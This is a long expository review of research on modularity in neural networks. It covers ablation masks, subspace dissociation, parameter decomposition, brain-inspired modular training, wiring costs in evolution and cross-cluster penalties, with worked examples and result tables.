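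The masks also revealed modules that don't match the rules a person would use. In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained a network to translate all kinds of command, such as "jump twice", into sequences of actions. They then learned a mask from data in which "jump" appeared only by itself and other verbs appeared in combinations. With this mask applied, accuracy on combinations containing "jump" fell sharply, and the mask had deleted almost half of the output weights for the jump action. If the network had applied one set of weights for "twice" to every verb, the mask would have kept everything needed for "jump twice", so the network evidently relied on weights specific to certain combinations.

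In classifiers of small photographs, some weights mattered for only one class. Removing the weights that only airplanes needed made the network label airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Mistakes like this give some idea of what the remaining shared weights respond to, which the mask itself doesn't show.

### Modules that no single neuron belongs to

A network can keep two functions apart even if every neuron takes part in both. Suppose two neurons store the values a and b as

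n₁ = (a + b)/√2 and n₂ = (a − b)/√2

Later layers can recover both values, since a = (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and b = (n₁ − n₂)/√2. If a = 3 and b = 1, the activations are about 2.83 and 1.41. Setting the first neuron to zero changes the recovered values to 1 and −1, and setting only the second to zero changes both to 2.

But a and b lie along separate directions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. The direction for a is the one in which both neurons increase equally. Subtracting the part of the activations along that direction leaves about 0.71 and −0.71. The recovered value of a is then 0, while b is still 1.

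A rotation isn't always enough. Suppose n₁ = a + b/√2 and n₂ = b/√2, so that the directions for a and b are only 45 degrees apart. To delete a without disturbing b, we have to remove the direction of the first neuron, and to delete b without disturbing a, we have to remove the direction in which both neurons increase equally. A rotation keeps the axes at right angles, so no rotation can align them with both directions. A map that stretches and skews the space can compute n₁ − n₂ = a and √2 × n₂ = b, and we can then delete either one.

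Saha and colleagues turned these cases into three levels of modularity. They multiply the activations h by a matrix Q and split the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_res)

The first two blocks should each serve one function, and the last holds everything else. If Q can only reorder the neurons (a permutation), the modules are groups of neurons. If Q can rotate them (an orthogonal matrix), the modules are subspaces at right angles to each other. The most flexible option allows Q to be any invertible matrix with a bounded condition number, which is the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. Without the bound, extreme stretching could make a trace of information look like a module. Ablating a block means setting it to zero, applying Q⁻¹ to return to the original neurons, and letting the network continue.

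For recurrent networks, they trained Q and two linear readouts, one producing the answers to task A from z_A alone and the other producing the answers to task B from z_B alone. This training rewards each block for containing enough information for its own task, but doesn't directly penalise it for containing information for the other. Every 100 rounds they also estimated how selective the ablations were, and kept the version that scored highest. The reported results come from running the full network on new trials with one block ablated at every time step.

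The networks had 256 neurons and learned 11 tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments. Two of the tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger, have no computation in common. Yang and colleagues (2019) had found groups of specialised neurons in networks with softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU, but not in networks with tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Saha and colleagues reproduced this. They counted a neuron as specialised if its activity varied more than three times as much on one task as on the other. By this criterion, 74% of the softplus neurons and 30% of the tanh neurons were specialised. They then measured the double dissociation index.

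| Allowed change of coordinates | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| None (neurons ranked by specialisation) | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better grouping of the tanh neurons raised the index only to 0.08. So the network had fairly clear modules only if a module could be a subspace rather than a group of neurons. In the networks that judge either motion or colour, even rotations gave an index near zero, and only the invertible maps separated the two judgements. The separation improved until each subspace had about 15 dimensions.

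No division of the neurons would reveal the modules in the tanh network, so a high n-cut for neuron clusters is weak evidence that a network has no modules.

### Vision and language models

Saha and colleagues made similar claims about pretrained vision and language models, but with weaker evidence. These models have no short list of tasks with right answers, so the researchers used pairs of inputs that share one property. For images, the properties were content and style. They combined 800 photographs with 800 painting styles, and trained Q so that two versions of the same scene would be close together in the content subspace and two scenes in the same style would be close in the style subspace. For a single image x with a partner x⁺, the loss for a subspace A is

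−log [ exp(sim(z_A(x), z_A(x⁺))/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sim(z_A(x), z_A(xⱼ⁻))/τ) ]

where sim measures similarity, the xⱼ⁻ are other images, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar ones. The loss is low when x is much closer to its partner than to the rest.

They tested the result by retrieval. For each new image, they found its 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many had the same style. In the image classifier Swin-Base, style matches were 16.1 times as common in the style subspace as in the content subspace. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 1.1 when Q could only reorder neurons. For content matches, the ratios between the subspaces for the same three kinds of map were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0. The three kinds of map ranked in the same order in most other vision models, but in the ResNet family, style retrieval was weak with all of them.

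For language models, the two properties were syntax and meaning. Rotations and invertible maps again did far better than reordering neurons. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that some of the success with meaning may be superficial, because paraphrases often shared many words with the original sentence. The result for syntax is more striking, since sentences with the same structure had few words in common.

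The paper's abstract describes these results as dissociations under ablation, but the experiments on vision and language measure retrieval. So do the appendix tests with silhouettes and with pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Only the experiments on recurrent networks remove a subspace and measure what the model can still do. The discussion lists such tests for vision models as a natural next step.

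This gap matters because retrieval, like the probes in the motion and colour networks, doesn't show that a model uses the information. Vision models could keep content and style in separate subspaces and still use both for everything.

### Dividing the weights into overlapping parts

The subspaces describe where a network keeps information at one layer, but they don't identify the weights that process it. Masks do pick out weights, but each weight has to be either in a module or out of it. That is too restrictive if the modules are at an angle to the neurons. Suppose a layer receives a and b in the rotated form above and has to double a, leave b alone, and pass both on in the same form. Its weight matrix is on the left:

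```
1.5  0.5     1  1      0.5  -0.5
0.5  1.5  =  1  1  +  -0.5   0.5
```

The first matrix on the right processes only a, and the second processes only b. Every weight in the layer is the sum of a contribution from each matrix, so deleting any weight disturbs both values. Clustering is misleading here. If we group the first input neuron with the first output neuron, and the second input neuron with the second output neuron, clusterability is 0.9, far above the chance level of 0.5, but each cluster carries half of a and half of b.

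Parameter decomposition methods try to write a network's weights as a sum of simpler parts. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all the weights as one long vector and the parts as simpler vectors, called parameter components. A module is then a direction in the space of possible weights, and it can span many neurons and several layers. Their example is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Changing the weights along one direction should remove this knowledge when the network needs it and have no effect on inputs about other subjects.

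Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) splits a network's weights into components, which it trains with three losses. The first makes the components add up to the original weights. The second limits how many are active: for each input, the method estimates how much each component matters, adds up only the most important ones, and requires the resulting network to give the same output as the original. The third loss favours components of low rank, whose matrices read and write few directions. The second loss rules out a neuron-by-neuron description, which adds up to the original network but needs too many parts for each input. The third rules out a single component containing the whole network, which isn't simple.

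Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance. In the toy model of superposition, it recovered a separate component for each feature even though the features shared neurons. It also worked, with small errors, on a network that computes more functions than it has neurons and on one that spreads each function over two or more layers.

APD needs a lot of memory because each component is as large as the whole network. For a network with 67 million weights, 1,000 components would take 67 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory needed by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each the product of one column and one row. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, a piece takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. The method also learns to predict which pieces each input needs, whereas APD uses a fixed cut-off,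 as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains. A related method, L3D, looks for directions in weight space that reconstruct the gradients for individual examples rather than the weights.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. For each input, deleting any combination of the pieces that the model doesn't need, fully or partially, should leave the output unchanged. This rules out pairs of pieces whose large effects cancel, because deleting only one would change the output. The previous method checked random combinations. If only one particular combination of 20 pieces did damage, random deletions would find it about once in a million attempts, so Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful combinations and trained against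 those.

The resulting pieces of the attention layers often span several attention heads. For example, two pairs of pieces respond to the word "it" together with a linking verb such as "is". Heads are the obvious candidates for modules in a transformer, so here again the functional parts don't follow the architecture. Bushnaq and colleagues found the pieces about as interpretable as the parts that activation-based methods produce. The main advantage they claim is that the pieces are parts of the original computation, whereas an activation-based method fits a substitute for it. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) shows that it's also possible to decompose only what matters for chosen data, which takes much less computing power.

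### Whether the search creates what it finds

All of these methods search a huge number of possible divisions, so they might find a convincing module in a network that has none. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* cites a result by Ramanujan and colleagues that networks with random weights contain subnetworks that classify images well. Finding a mask that leaves a subnetwork able to do a task therefore doesn't prove that the original network did the task that way. The reversed masks of Csordás and colleagues are better evidence, because deleting the module's weights left the rest of the network unable to do the task.

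There is fairly good evidence that the subspace results are not an artefact. Random maps and shuffled answers produced almost no dissociation in the motion and colour networks, and random labels brought the retrieval ratios for Swin-Base down to about 1. The search also found little or no separation where none was expected. When one task was the same as another plus a memory delay, the highest index for any setting was 0.05 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks. In a set of digits drawn in different styles, the method could separate content from style, but not content from the digit shown, which is part of the content.

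The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. The 0.47 for tanh networks is the best result over all the subspace sizes and stretching limits that Saha and colleagues tried, so a typical setting would presumably score lower. They also ran the controls with shuffled answers on a different set of tasks. Neither point casts doubt on the dissociation itself, because the failed cases scored so close to zero.

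Parameter decomposition has a different problem because it assumes a kind of modularity from the start. Bushnaq and colleagues take for granted that a network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input, and they say that a network that did couldn't be decomposed into separate functional units at all. A failure of this assumption would be visible, because the method would have to either keep many pieces active or get the outputs wrong. But good scores can't establish that the pieces are the only correct way to divide the network. Bushnaq and colleagues remark in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist in networks more complex than toy models.

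### Whether a hidden module is legible

A learned transformation does not by itself prevent people from understanding a module. For 256 neurons, the matrix Q has 65,536 entries, but nobody needs to read them to use the module, because a computer can apply Q, isolate the subspace and delete it. The module's location is hard to state, but a description of what it does could still be short.

More seriously, the modules may stop being separate at the next step. Each neuron applies its nonlinear function separately, which can mix values stored in directions that don't line up with single neurons. In the two-neuron example, if a = 1 and b = 3, the activations are 2.83 and −1.41. A ReLU sets the negative one to zero, and the recovered values are then 2 and 2. If b were 0, the recovered value of a would still be 1. The two values were perfectly separable before the ReLU, but predicting a after it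 requires knowing b as well. Modules that line up with the neurons don't have this problem.

Ablation at every time step partly tests for such mixing, because later computations have to work without the removed part. But in the networks with 11 tasks, each trial involves only one task, so the two functions never have to run at the same time. The motion and colour networks are a harder test, since they always receive both kinds of evidence, though they only have to report one. Removing the block of leftover dimensions from these networks lowered accuracy on both judgements from 87% to about 72%. Each judgement relies on this shared block outside its own module, which an explanation of the motion subspace alone would leave out.

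Saha and colleagues also supplied the subspaces' labels themselves, by choosing two functions and finding the subspace for each. This gives a module a name, such as "motion", but doesn't explain how the network weighs the evidence over time. Parameter decomposition doesn't need a list of functions, so it can find parts that nobody thought to look for, but someone then has to work out what each part does.

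A good test of such an explanation is to use it to change the network and check whether the change has the predicted effect. Bushnaq and colleagues did this once, by hand-editing the weights involved in their model's predictions about emotions. They call the edit a proof of concept, and it covers one behaviour in a small model. It is still more direct evidence of understanding than any of the separation scores, because the edit depends on knowing what the edited part does.

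## Training with a cost on connection length

A developer can train a network so that its modules form where people can see them, instead of searching for modules after training. *Seeing is Believing*, by Liu and colleagues, introduced brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which gives every neuron a position and penalizes long connections. Its modules are groups of neurons. On small tasks, the resulting networks are often simple enough to draw, and a few are simple enough to write out as formulas. However, much of this simplicity comes from having few weights, and some of the modularity comes from the penalty rather than the task.

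### The cost of a connection

BIMT places the neurons of a fully connected network in a plane. Each layer forms a horizontal row of width A with evenly spaced neurons, and a vertical distance y* separates neighbouring rows. The length of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two neurons plus the vertical distance:

d = |x − x′| + y*

Each weight w costs d|w|, its absolute size times its length, and each bias b costs y*|b|. Training then minimises

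ℓ = ℓ_pred + λ(ℓ_w + ℓ_b)

where ℓ_pred is the ordinary loss on the task, ℓ_w and ℓ_b are the total costs of the weights and biases, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For tasks involving formulas, Liu and colleagues set the network's width to A = 2 and the vertical distance between layers to y* = 0.1. A weight w that spans a horizontal distance of 1.0 adds (1.0 + 0.1)|w| = 1.1|w| to the penalty, while a vertical weight of the same size adds 0.1|w|. The penalty therefore pushes the long weight towards zero 11 times as hard, and the task loss must be 11 times as sensitive to that weight to keep it from reaching zero.

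If A is zero, all connections between neighbouring layers have the same length, and the training penalty becomes an ordinary L1 penalty. A larger A makes position matter more, while a larger y* increases the penalty on every weight, however short its connection. Multiplying A and y* by the same factor and dividing λ by that factor leaves the penalty unchanged, so A = 2, y* = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 give the same penalty as A = 20, y* = 1 and λ = 0.001. For the formulas, λ was 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 again for the last 5,000. This schedule presumably lets the network learn the task, simplify, and then recover some accuracy.

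### Swapping neurons

Gradient descent can shrink the weights on long connections, but it can't move a neuron. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, arranged in columns at x = 0 and x = 1. It has to process each input separately and send the result to the output in the same column. It has learned to do this with the hidden neurons swapped, so the left input reaches the left output through the right hidden neuron, and the right input reaches the right output through the left one. If all four weights are 2, the length penalty is 4 × 2 × 1.1 = 8.8. With vertical connections, it would be 4 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.8.

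To reach the shorter wiring gradually, training would have to shrink the diagonal weights while growing vertical ones. Halfway through, all eight weights would be 1. If the biases are zero, both hidden neurons would then receive the sum of the two inputs, and the two outputs would be identical. The network would have to get worse at the task before its wiring could get shorter, so gradient descent leaves the wiring as it is.

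Swapping the two hidden neurons, along with their weights and biases, solves the problem in one step. The network still computes exactly the same function because of permutation symmetry, but BIMT's penalty on connection length differs between the two orderings.

Trying every ordering would take too long, so BIMT moves only the neurons with the largest weights. It gives each neuron an importance score:

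s = sum of |incoming weights| + sum of |outgoing weights|

Every 200 steps, BIMT picks the k neurons with the highest scores in each layer, where k is 6 for the formulas and 30 for most other tasks. In the example, both hidden neurons score 4. A neuron with weights near zero isn't worth moving. For each neuron it picks, BIMT checks a swap with every other neuron in the layer and makes the one that lowers the connection cost most, if any does. Inputs and outputs can usually be swapped too. Because BIMT handles one layer at a time, it can miss improvements that require moving neurons in several layers at once.

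### Tests on small tasks

Liu and colleagues began with formulas whose structure they knew in advance.

| Structure | Function to learn | Network after training |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³ | Two separate modules, one for x₂ and x₄, the other for x₁ and x₃ |
| Shared features | x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃² | A layer with three active neurons, one for each square |
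| Composition | √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²) | A layer with one active neuron, which closely follows the quantity under the root |

These networks kept so few weights that Liu and colleagues could write down how they worked. The hidden neurons apply σ(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU. In the network for independent functions, squaring looks like this:

x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x)

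At x = 1 this gives 0.98, and at x = −1 it gives 0.83, but the right answer is 1 both times. The module squares numbers crudely, but a reader with a calculator can predict its output, including where it will be wrong, which makes it more legible than most modules in neural networks.

The two moons task is to tell which of two interlocking crescents a point belongs to. BIMT left the network with six useful hidden neurons. The network is easy to understand mainly because it is so small, and Liu and colleagues wrote the whole classifier as a single formula. Setting any one of the remaining weights to zero made the network misclassify some points.

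A harder test used S₄, the group of 24 ways to rearrange four objects. The network received two rearrangements and had to output their combination. After training, only nine of the 32 numbers representing each rearrangement were still active. A 3 × 3 matrix, which also has nine entries, can represent each element of S₄, and Liu and colleagues treated the match as support for an earlier theory that networks learn such representations. One easily described neuron is +1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. The others respond to subgroups or to shifted copies of them, called cosets.

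However, an appendix to the preprint indicates that the simplest explanation for the matching count of nine is at best incomplete. If the network had learned the matrices in different coordinates, a linear map would convert them into the numbers it learned. The best map that Liu and colleagues found left 56% of the squared size of those numbers unexplained, and 100 different starting points gave the same result. They conjecture that the network combines several representations into one with fewer non-zero entries.

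For the MNIST digits, Liu and colleagues arranged the neurons in three dimensions so that the pixels kept their positions in the image. The network dropped the pixels at the edges, which are always blank, and the outputs for 1 and 7 became neighbours. In the first layer, 38 features had large weights. They describe these features as more complex than edge detectors but don't give each one a function. They also suggest that the network uses the absence of a pattern as evidence for a digit, because most weights in the middle layer are negative and most in the last layer are positive. The preprint's appendix gives the opposite signs, so the suggestion needs checking.

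### The loss of accuracy

In the preprint, BIMT lowered accuracy on MNIST from 98.5% to 98.0% and left it at 100% on two moons and S₄. The loss rose roughly eightfold on the shared-features formulas (from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.5 × 10⁻⁵), roughly elevenfold on the composition formula (from 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻³), and by only about a quarter on the independent functions.

The ratios are large partly because the initial errors were very small. A squared error of 1.3 × 10⁻³ means the network is typically off by about 0.04, on outputs that can reach 2.8. That loss of accuracy may be worthwhile for a physicist looking for the form of an unknown law. The loss of accuracy on MNIST is also uncertain. In the published version of the paper, Liu and colleagues averaged over five random seeds and got 98.5% accuracy without a penalty and 98.2% with BIMT, a difference about as large as the variation between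 seeds.

An ordinary L1 penalty reduced accuracy much less than the length penalty did on the shared-features and composition formulas, with losses of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Most of the extra error on these formulas seems to come from penalizing connection length rather than from removing weights, although the comparison depends on the strength of each penalty.

### What sparsity, length and swapping each contribute

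The published version also reports Newman's Q for each network, so readers can estimate how much of the modularity comes from L1 alone.

| Task | No penalty | L1 penalty | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Shared features | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Composition | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Two moons | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| S₄ | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| MNIST | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

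BIMT has the highest Q on every task, but L1 alone produces 74% to 82% of the increase in Q on the three formula tasks. L1 produces about half of the increase on S₄ and only 16% on MNIST, so the length penalty and neuron swapping matter most on the tasks whose structure is least obvious to a person.

An L1 penalty can separate functions even though it ignores the distance between neurons, because mixing functions increases the sum of the absolute weights. Storing two values, a and b, in separate neurons takes two weights of 1, whose absolute values add up to 2. Storing them in the rotated form (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 takes four weights of size 0.71, whose absolute values add up to 2.83. The squares add up to 2 in both cases, so an L2 penalty is the same for both, while an L1 penalty is lower when each neuron stores one value. Some of the rise in Q may still be an artefact of sparsity, and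 shuffling the weights of the L1 networks would show how much.

Liu and colleagues compared the parts of their method on another problem, in which a network has to compute x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. They judged the network diagrams by eye. With L1 alone, the network was fairly sparse but had no clear modules. With the length cost but no swapping, some long connections remained. The full method gave the simplest diagram, with two parallel modules, and a lower test loss than L1 alone. When they deleted the smallest weights to see how few each network needed, the full method and the version without swapping did best, so swapping may do little to reduce the number of weights a network needs.

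Swapping neurons' positions can't by itself make a network more modular. Under a plain L1 penalty, it only gives essentially the same network a tidier layout. It changes which connections survive only if training then penalizes connection length based on the new positions.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, tested the combination of a length penalty and swaps on small networks that learned to play games from rewards. They also changed how the penalty depends on weight size. L1 penalises two weights of 1 as much as one weight of 2. Their penalty uses the logarithm of one plus the weight's size, which gives 1.39 for the pair and 1.10 for the single weight before scaling by length, so it favours a few large weights over many small ones. Leaving out either the length scaling or the swaps produced less modular networks. With both, a network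 that moved an agent through a three-dimensional grid developed a module for each axis, and the inputs for each coordinate lined up with the actions for moving along that axis.

### Wiring costs in evolution

The idea that a cost on connections produces modules is much older than BIMT. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) traces it to the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal in 1899. According to this connection-cost hypothesis, modules in brains and other biological networks evolved as a side effect of selection for lower connection costs, not because modules are useful. The paper notes that a 1992 study by Jacobs and Jordan found more modularity in simulated networks that favoured short connections, but that later work with other learning algorithms failed to reproduce the result.

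Clune and colleagues tested the hypothesis with simulated evolution. Each network received input from an artificial retina of eight pixels and had to determine whether both the left and the right half contained an object. In one set of 50 runs, selection favoured only performance. In the other, it also favoured a low sum of squared connection lengths. After 25,000 generations, the median Q was 0.18 without the connection cost and 0.42 with it. When the researchers split each network in two so as to maximise Q, the left and right inputs fell into different modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none without it.

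The networks with a connection cost also performed better, with a median score of 100% against 98%. When the task changed to detecting an object in either half, they typically adapted within 3 generations, while the others took 65. Under BIMT, though, accuracy tends to fall. Clune and colleagues suggest that the connection cost improves performance because networks with fewer connections have fewer parameters to optimise. This probably helps a search by random mutation more than it helps gradient descent, which works well with many parameters.

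Penalizing the number of connections, whatever their length, gave similar results, so the penalty on length was not essential. Q was still 0.35 when the positions of the inputs were shuffled so that the pixels of each half were no longer next to each other. This agrees with the large contribution of plain L1 to the formula networks. A network with few connections is often modular already, and a penalty on length mainly adds to that modularity.

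The main alternative to connection costs as an explanation for modularity in biology is that environments keep changing in ways that recombine the same subproblems. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) states that this can produce modules only at certain rates of change. The two explanations are compatible, and Clune and colleagues got the highest modularity by combining connection costs with changing environments.

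### Modules on a grid

If wiring costs shaped the brain, they might also make an artificial network resemble a brain. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied BIMT to recurrent networks with 400 hidden neurons on a 20 by 20 grid. The networks learned 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments, many of which share steps. They ended up using about 100 neurons, mostly near the middle of the grid. The team grouped these neurons into functional clusters by how much each neuron's activity varied on each task, and found that neurons in the same cluster were close together on the grid.

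To check this, the team counted isolated neurons (those with no neighbour from their own cluster) and measured how widely each cluster spread. They then scattered the important neurons at random 10,000 times and repeated the measurements. The BIMT network had far fewer isolated neurons and more compact clusters than its scattered versions, while networks with an L1 penalty or no penalty looked no different from theirs.

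This is good evidence that neurons with similar functions became neighbours, but much weaker evidence that the functions became more distinct. Position has no effect on an L1 network, so we wouldn't expect its clusters to form patches, but they could be just as specialised. Removing a patch and measuring which tasks the network then performs worse on would settle this, but *Growing Brains* doesn't report such a test.

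The layout did not reduce performance compared with L1. In the main experiment, BIMT gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. When the neurons were in a line instead of a grid, or when the network had to learn 84 harder tasks, the two methods had similar trade-offs and the clusters still formed.

### Modules without a layout

Networks can also develop modules when their neurons have no positions. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each of a single input. Such a network could compute the functions in four separate channels, or it could mix the inputs in early layers and unmix them later. There are many more ways to mix the inputs than to keep them separate, and ordinary training produces networks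 that mix them.

Qian and colleagues added random noise to each neuron's activation h during training, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. With α = 0, every neuron received the same amount of noise, and no modules formed. With α = 1, the noise resembles the Poisson-like firing of real neurons, whose variability grows with their firing rate. With α = 2, the typical size of the noise is proportional to the activation. The network divided into four modules with α = 1 and with α = 2.

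The explanation starts from the amount that noise adds to the squared error. For a network with one hidden layer, the average increase is

ΔL = σₙ² Σ W²|h|^α

where σₙ sets the strength of the noise and the sum runs over every outgoing weight W of every hidden neuron. With α = 0 the activations drop out, leaving an L2 penalty, which doesn't discourage mixing. With a positive α, the noise does most damage where a strongly active neuron has large outgoing weights. In networks with ReLU-like neurons, this favours neurons that respond selectively to one input, because selective responses keep the total activation low.

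Adding this expression to the loss as a penalty, summed over all layers, produced modules without the need for noise. Dropout also produced modules. If it removes an activation h with probability p, the average squared disturbance is ph², which has the same form as the α = 2 case. This may explain why dropout made the digit networks of Filan and colleagues easier to cluster. Networks with tanh neurons became much less modular under the penalty, which fits the lack of neuron clusters in the tanh networks that Saha and colleagues studied.

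Forming these modules takes a lot of data. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, a network needs examples close enough together to show that changing the input has no effect. Qian and colleagues found that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If one input needed ten examples, four inputs would need about 10,000 and ten inputs about 10 billion.

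### Structure from the task or from the penalty

A modular network is informative only if its modules reflect something about the task, and some results suggest that they do. BIMT produced different layouts for the three kinds of formula, and each layout matched the formula. In one game that Soligo and colleagues used, an agent has to reach the correct one of two keys. Both of the network's movement modules kept using the input that identifies the key, however strong the penalty, because neither could work without it.

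In a more demanding test from the noise study, Qian and colleagues mixed two of the four values by a 45-degree rotation, either before or after the four functions. The networks trained with the penalty confined the mixing to the first layer or the last, as each task required, and kept all four channels separate elsewhere. A penalty that forced every layer into four blocks would have prevented the networks from solving either task.

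But penalties also produce modularity that the task doesn't call for. Clune and colleagues evolved networks to report whether any four of the retina's eight pixels were on, a question that can't be divided into left and right halves. A connection cost raised Q even here, though less than on the divisible task. Randomly generated networks with lower connection costs also tended to be more modular, whether or not they could do anything useful. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), networks with a distance cost kept becoming more modular as the penalty increased. The task hadn't changed, so the additional modularity must have come from the penalty.

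A strong penalty can also change what a network does. Soligo and colleagues trained networks to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. As the penalty increased, the networks relied more on information about the goal and less on information about the obstacles, and their success rate fell moderately. Their modules also became fully independent. Someone looking only at the wiring might conclude that the task splits neatly by direction, when the networks had become simpler partly by using less information about the obstacles.

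Features that persist across many settings, such as the shared key input, are therefore better evidence about the task than the number of modules in any one network. Liu and colleagues report that the detailed connections can also change considerably from one random seed to another, even when the overall shape stays similar.

Even a faithful picture of a BIMT network explains only that network. An ordinary network with the same accuracy may solve the task in another way, and the S₄ result shows that the penalty can lead to representations unlike the standard ones. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to understand a model already in use, but not for someone who just wants a usable model that people can understand, because they can replace the ordinary network with the modular one.

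### Larger networks

None of these experiments shows that the method works on a large model. The game-playing networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the recurrent ones had 400 neurons. Nainani (2024) used a small digit classifier in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The transformer that Liu and colleagues trained with BIMT had only two layers and performed a simple regression. They list scale among the method's main open problems and ask whether fine-tuning could make a large language model more modular.

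The search for swaps would be larger but still possible. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so with k = 30 BIMT would have to consider about 92,000 swaps in that layer each time. The architecture of a transformer is a bigger obstacle. Each layer of a simple network can have its own order of neurons, but a transformer's layers share the residual stream, so Liu and colleagues had to use a single order of the stream's dimensions for all of them. An order that shortens connections in one layer may lengthen them in another. Within attention layers, only neurons in the same head can change places, although whole heads can swap.

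They also removed layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers in the stream, because it works against sparsity. Their small transformer still worked without it, but most large language models need some form of normalisation to train stably, so BIMT would have to be adapted to work with it.

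## Training with a penalty on links between clusters

A developer can also train a network to form separate modules without giving its neurons positions. Each neuron belongs to a cluster, and training penalises every link between clusters. Golechha and colleagues based such a penalty on clusterability (C), the share of squared weight that lies inside clusters. Because the penalty requires neither a layout nor a search for neurons to swap, they could apply it to language models such as GPT-2.

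The work went through three versions, and its conclusion changed. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) tested small image classifiers. A larger study, *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), followed in February 2025. In July 2025 the team revised it and renamed it *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, removing "aids interpretability" because the clusters turned out to be separate but not specialised.

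### How the penalty works

Training minimises

L = L_task − λ(C₁ + C₂ + …)

where L_task is the ordinary loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and there is one C for each weight matrix that the developer wants to divide. The 2025 study gives λ as 40 in the text and 20 in its table of settings, but Golechha and colleagues report similar results for various values.

If S is the sum of all squared weights in a matrix, differentiating C shows what the penalty does to a single weight w:

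- inside a cluster, C changes at the rate 2w(1 − C)/S
- between clusters, C changes at the rate −2wC/S

In the earlier 4 by 4 matrix, with weights of 2 inside the clusters and 1 between them, C is 0.8 and S is 40, so the rates are +0.02 for weights inside clusters and −0.04 for weights between them. Training shrinks the links between clusters and enlarges the ones inside, and the enlargement stops as C approaches 1. As with an L2 penalty, the push on a weight is proportional to its size, so links between clusters become weak but rarely reach exactly zero. An L1 penalty pushes equally hard at every size and can remove a link completely.

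The developer has to decide in advance which neurons belong together. In the 2024 experiments, the network trained normally for one pass through the data. Spectral clustering then divided one layer, and the network trained for ten more passes with the penalty. Golechha and colleagues also tried clustering by gradients, on the theory that weights that training adjusts together probably belong to the same circuit. This gave a slightly better initial division, but the advantage disappeared during training. In the 2025 study, they divided each layer into equal blocks, usually four, of neighbouring neurons and by default applied the penalty from the first training step.

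Dividing a new network into arbitrary blocks does no harm, because the order of its neurons has no meaning yet and any block can learn any part of the task. In a pretrained language model, the neurons already have functions, so fine-tuning has to break up existing computations that cross the new boundaries.

### How separate the clusters became

Ordinary training produced little separation between clusters. When Golechha and colleagues took a network trained normally to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes and divided it into two clusters, C was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. C was lower with more clusters.

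The penalty raised C a great deal in every model the paper describes. These include a fully connected network for the MNIST digits, a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m on Wikipedia text and, for the July version, one of Google's Gemma models on chemistry. For Pythia-70m, they report C for different numbers of clusters.

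| Clusters | Chance level | C before fine-tuning | C after two passes with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

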